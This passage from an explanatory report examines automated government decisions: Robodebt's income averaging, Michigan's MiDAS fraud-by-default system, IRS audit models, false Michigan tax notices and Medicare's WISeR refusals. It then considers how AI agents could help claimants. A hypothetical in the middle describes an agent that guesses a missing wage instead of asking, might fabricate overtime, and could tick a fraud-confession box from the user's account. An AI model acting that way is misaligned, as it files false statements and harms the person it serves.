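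If an income of A$1,000 would have cut his benefit by A$400 a fortnight, the department would demand 13 times A$400, or A$5,200, even though he owed nothing. The tax office had the right total and he had filed correct reports. The error came entirely from assuming that he had earned the same amount every fortnight. That assumption is harmless for someone with steady wages, but it fails for casual and seasonal workers, who often need benefits between jobs. If his employer had told the tax office that he worked only from July to December, he might have avoided the debt, because the department often averaged pay over only the period the employer reported.

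The department left it to him to show that he had not worked in March, perhaps with pay slips from a firm that had since closed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Federal Court of Australia quotes these findings. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

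Robodebt unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

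The government has since refunded or cancelled the debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. A new settlement followed, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. Under it, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation.

About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to SBS, so the compensation averages A$3,800 each before deducting the A$35 million that goes to the company that funded the case. Someone who repaid an averaged debt can either take A$1,750 without producing evidence or ask for an individual assessment of their losses. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class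 action settlement*, fixed payments are expected by March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, some 13 years after the scheme began.

The class action lawyers put the total won or refunded at more than A$2.4 billion, according to Information Age. That figure seems to include cancelled debts that nobody had paid.

### MiDAS: fraud by default

Michigan's unemployment agency used the same kind of averaging as Robodebt in MiDAS, the computer system it opened to claimants in October 2013. MiDAS spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over 13 weeks. A woman who earned $6,500 by mid-February and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in every week of March, when she was claiming benefits. MiDAS could then record that she had committed fraud, a harsher finding than the debt Robodebt would have assigned her.

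The claimants who sued described the process in a complaint, which a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan summarised in 2018 in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.* MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. One question asked whether she had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The questionnaire did not explain why she was under suspicion. If she chose the wrong answer or did not answer, the system recorded deliberate fraud.

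A claimant found to have committed fraud owed the benefits plus a penalty of four times their value, so a dispute over $2,000 became a debt of $10,000. She had 30 days to appeal. But MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, and some questionnaires went to accounts that people no longer used. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, learned of a 2014 finding only when she applied for benefits again in 2015.

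The evidence later contradicted some of these allegations. Four plaintiffs remained by the 2023 appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The appeals court found that the agency had sent each of them notices months or years before it took any money, and that the notices explained the finding and gave them 30 days to protest.

Most of the fraud findings were wrong. In the state's first partial review, 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The full review covered 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that staff had also handled. In all, the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70% of those in the full review.

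Staff let through almost 10,000 findings that the agency later reversed. The lower rate for staff doesn't measure how much human review helped, because the agency may have sent them different cases.

A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The state said that in most of these cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, they had not earned the wages in the weeks they claimed. Partway through the review of cases that staff had handled, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In another 15%, staff changed the result after they managed to reach the claimant and get more information.

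### Who got compensation in Michigan

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and state law now forbids finding fraud based only on a mismatch detected by a computer. After the full review, the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million.

Compensation took longer and reached fewer people. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement in January 2024. The agency blamed computer errors for about 40,000 false accusations, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), but the settlement covered only people who had lost money without a chance to defend themselves. The state supreme court had also excluded anyone whose first loss came before 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed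 claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan that class members would get back more than they had lost.

The federal lawsuit went less well for claimants. States are generally immune from such claims for damages, so the claimants sued officials and the companies that had built or overseen the system. In 2023 the appeals court ruled that two supervisors were also immune, because no earlier case had clearly established that their forms and procedures were unlawful. Claims against two of the companies were still pending.

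Workers later sued Michigan's unemployment agency over a similar mistake. It had ordered them to repay pandemic benefits before deciding their appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2024). The case settled for about $55 million, of which about $34 million was to go to 23,212 people after fees and other costs, according to Legal Reader.

### Choosing tax returns to audit

The IRS uses AI at an earlier stage, to help decide whom to investigate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI there in June 2025. Of these, 43 concerned compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. Most such tools score returns or reports by risk, or recommend an audit or investigation, and an official then decides whether to go ahead.

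An audit is less drastic than a default finding of fraud because the taxpayer can answer before the IRS demands anything. It still takes an honest person's time, and they may have to pay an accountant. Better selection would spare some of these people an audit, and IRS officials told GAO that good models help reduce the number of audits that end with no change in tax. They also warned that the models are trained on the results of past audits, and that with fewer staff the IRS will carry out fewer audits.

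Outsiders can't easily judge how well the selection works. The IRS may keep 65 of the 126 uses off its public list because they are sensitive or still in the research stage. GAO also found tools for building criminal cases that were missing even from the internal list. The team that oversees AI at the IRS had lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

### Michigan's false tax notices

In April 2026, Michigan's new tax system sent about 27,000 letters telling people that they owed tax they had already paid, or had to give back a refund. The Michigan Department of Treasury's *Tax Year 2025 Solutions Tracker* (2026) traces the fault to how the letters displayed estimated payments and credits carried over from earlier years. The state had recorded the payments correctly, and taxpayers could see them in their online accounts.

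The state began mailing corrected letters on 5 May. At a hearing in June, officials said that the error affected less than 1% of the 5.1 million people who had filed, and promised to credit anyone who had paid by mistake. An accountant told lawmakers that some of the corrections were wrong too, LeBlanc reports.

Nobody had accused these taxpayers of fraud, but they still faced a deadline. The state told them they didn't need to do anything, then added that anyone who disagreed with a letter should appeal if their right to do so was about to expire and no correction had come. People who had done nothing wrong therefore had to keep track of the date on a letter the state knew was false.

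### How Medicare's contractors earn money from refusals

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, traditionally paid for most treatments without prior approval. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there need approval for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests, and Medicare encourages them to use AI. If a doctor provides the treatment without requesting approval, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

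The companies earn their fees on refusals. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, bases each fee on Medicare's average spending on the treatment in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If the average were $1,000 and the company's share after these adjustments were 10%, the company would earn $100 for a refusal.

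Several rules limit the company's incentive to refuse requests. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each review but can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment. It loses that payment if the refusal is overturned. CMS also audits decisions and can cut the pay of companies that make mistakes.

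A company can still profit from a wrong refusal that nobody challenges. If it wrongly refused 100 requests at $100 each and doctors overturned 60 of them, it would keep $4,000 for the other 40 unless an audit caught them. The most useful audit would therefore sample refusals that nobody appealed.

The start was chaotic. Medicare sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that one company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when its limit for a first decision was three days. Another had sent no decision letters at all. Hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

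EFF, the digital rights group, obtained the letters and about 1,000 pages of other records by suing. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients. Hanson points out that the warning letters themselves don't establish that anyone lost needed care.

Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared treatment in the six pilot states with treatment in the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer of the back injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other treatments, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). The gap was widest in the first three months. Whether the pilot is working depends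 on whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, which the researchers could not determine. They also could not determine how much of the drop came from refusals and how much from doctors who stopped requesting approval.

Congress could still end the pilot, which is due to run until the end of 2031. The Senate voted in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee had approved a bill that would cut off its money. The current stopgap funding expires on 11 December.

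### Software on both sides of a claim

Some agencies have adopted AI to cope with surges in demand, so a citizen's agent may increasingly deal with other software. Suppose the American cleaner's agent can't find her March pay slip. It enters February's wage of $900 instead of asking her, much as the agents in Propel's test guessed at missing answers. She earned $1,200 in March, so the agency pays her slightly too much. In the summer, the agency's software compares her claim with her employer's wage report, finds the $300 gap and posts a notice in her online account giving her ten days to explain.

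If the agent still has access, it can find the notice that morning, fetch the pay slip and draft a reply with the right figure. If it kept a record showing that the $900 was the agent's own estimate, she has good evidence that she didn't lie. She would still have to repay the extra benefit, and she might have to explain why she signed a form without checking it.

She may have cancelled the agent once the agency approved her claim, or its permission may have expired. In either case, nobody reads the notice. Under rules like those of MiDAS, the agency would make a finding of fraud over a $300 mistake on the eleventh day because she had not replied.

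An agent that replies without consulting her could do more damage than one that misses the deadline. It has already guessed once, and it might guess again by explaining the gap with overtime she never worked. If the notice asks whether she intentionally gave false information, the agent might tick "yes" because the figure was false, and the agency would then have what looks like a confession sent from her account. An agent should never answer an accusation by itself. It should show the person the notice straight away, with the deadline and the relevant documents.

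The cleaner may also need a different helper at this point. The dispute is about a mistake her agent made, and the agent's maker might have to compensate her, so the maker has some reason to prefer an explanation that blames someone else.

Agents could also make such notices more common. If most people can answer within minutes, an agency may see little harm in sending a notice for every small mismatch. People without an agent would have to answer them all by hand in the same ten days.

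### What an agent could have done for the victims

An agent would have helped many people with a Robodebt. It could have arranged the warehouse worker's pay slips and bank statements by fortnight and shown that he earned nothing after December. It might also have noticed that the A$1,000 was exactly his yearly pay divided by 26, and asked the department what law allowed it to average his pay this way.

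Some people could not reply because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An agent with standing permission to watch for official letters could have alerted a relative or an advice centre. But someone would have had to set it up beforehand, and people in that position are among the least likely to have done so.

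Agents could not have made the department obey the law. A tribunal rejected income averaging many times, but the department kept using it. Even if thousands of agents had each won their user's case, the scheme could have continued for everyone else. The agents would also have struggled to cite the earlier rulings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-instance social security decisions where people can easily find them. If users agreed, agents could send the outcomes of disputes to a legal aid group, which might notice a pattern that no single claimant could see.

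With MiDAS, an agent that checked the claimant's account daily could have met the ten-day limit. It could then have used weekly pay slips to answer many of the accusations. If the claimant had thrown the slips away, the agent would have needed weekly figures from the employer, which the state's own reviewers often struggled to get.

But the plaintiffs said that the agency never sent some questionnaires, ignored many written appeals and left more than 90% of calls about appeals unanswered. An agent can't reply to a questionnaire that was never sent, and its appeals would have gone to the same office. Few people would keep an agent monitoring an account for years after their benefits had ended.

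A careful agent might have helped more by preventing errors. Bridge Michigan reported that in one year, 78% of Michigan's improper benefit denials resulted from inadvertent mistakes by claimants. An agent could prevent some of these mistakes by asking claimants for missing facts, but it would add to them if it guessed.

The Michigan tax letters of 2026 would have been the easiest for an agent to handle, because it could have compared each letter with the payments shown in the online account. But it would have had to keep checking the state's notices, because the state first listed the faulty letters as those dated 30 March to 17 April, then changed the dates to 7 to 28 April. An agent that read only the first notice could have told someone to ignore a letter of 2 April that the state no longer considered faulty.

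### AI use as grounds for suspicion

None of the systems described here is known to treat a filing as suspicious because an AI wrote it, though agencies might come to do so. Robodebt and MiDAS compared income records, and GAO describes no IRS tool that selects a return because an AI system prepared it. The closest practices concern automated behaviour. Britain's driving test agency suspends learners whose searches don't look like normal personal use, and Login.gov checks typing and mouse movements for signs of automation or fraud.

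Signs of AI use would be poor evidence of fraud even if dishonest people used AI more often. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claims are dishonest, and that 60% of dishonest claimants use an AI agent but only 30% of honest ones do. An agency that investigated every claim made with an AI agent would examine 12 dishonest claims and 294 honest ones, so 96% of the claims it investigated would be honest.

### Real fraud and the case for checks

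Agencies have good reason to look for false claims. After the MiDAS scandal, Michigan paid billions of dollars to actual fraudsters during the pandemic. A later audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes, according to Bridge Michigan. Fraud also hurts honest people, for example when a thief claims benefits in their name or when the agency slows every payment to look for thieves. Medicare officials say that prior approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

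This is a good reason to compare records, but not enough to treat a mismatch as proof. Michigan's own review found that most people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, so the computer had often found a real overpayment. If the agency had asked each of them about it and recovered only what they owed, it would have protected public money without calling tens of thousands of people frauds. Robodebt is harder to defend, because its averaging could create an overpayment where there was none.

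Stopping payments doesn't prove that the money was being wasted, because refusing genuine claims also saves money. So the fall in treatment under WISeR can't yet count as a success.

### Reasons, human review and a hearing before recovery

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which would apply to any agency that automates decisions. It recommended that people have a clear way to get automated decisions reviewed, that the department's website explain the process in plain language, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a public body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias.

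The notice itself should state the record the agency relied on, the weeks in question, the amount for each week and how the agency calculated it. A general explanation on a website would not have told the warehouse worker where his A$1,000 came from. If the agency also sent the details in the notice as structured data, an AI agent could compare them with his pay slips line by line.

Human review protects people only if the reviewer has the time, evidence and freedom to disagree. The Michigan plaintiffs alleged that after August 2015 staff exercised no more discretion than the computer had. WISeR requires a clinician to confirm each refusal, but that clinician works for a company that earns money from refusals. Agencies could publish how often reviewers overrule the software and how often reviewers are then overruled on appeal. If reviewers almost never disagree with the software but appeals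 often succeed, the review is probably a formality.

The third safeguard is to wait before taking the money. The Royal Commission recommended that staff neither start nor continue recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows it. In the US, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that the state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare benefits. The court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) found the law less clear when an agency pursues money it paid out earlier, as both Robodebt and MiDAS did.

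A pause during disputes doesn't help people who don't know they have something to dispute. Michigan's auditor general found that many people accused by MiDAS never received a notice, according to Michigan Public (2016). An agency should therefore not treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. If a claimant doesn't reply, the agency could try another address, phone her, or ask her employer for her weekly earnings, and accuse her only if it has evidence of what she earned and that she meant to deceive. This takes more staff time than finding fraud by default, but Michigan later had to review more than 60,000 cases by hand anyway.
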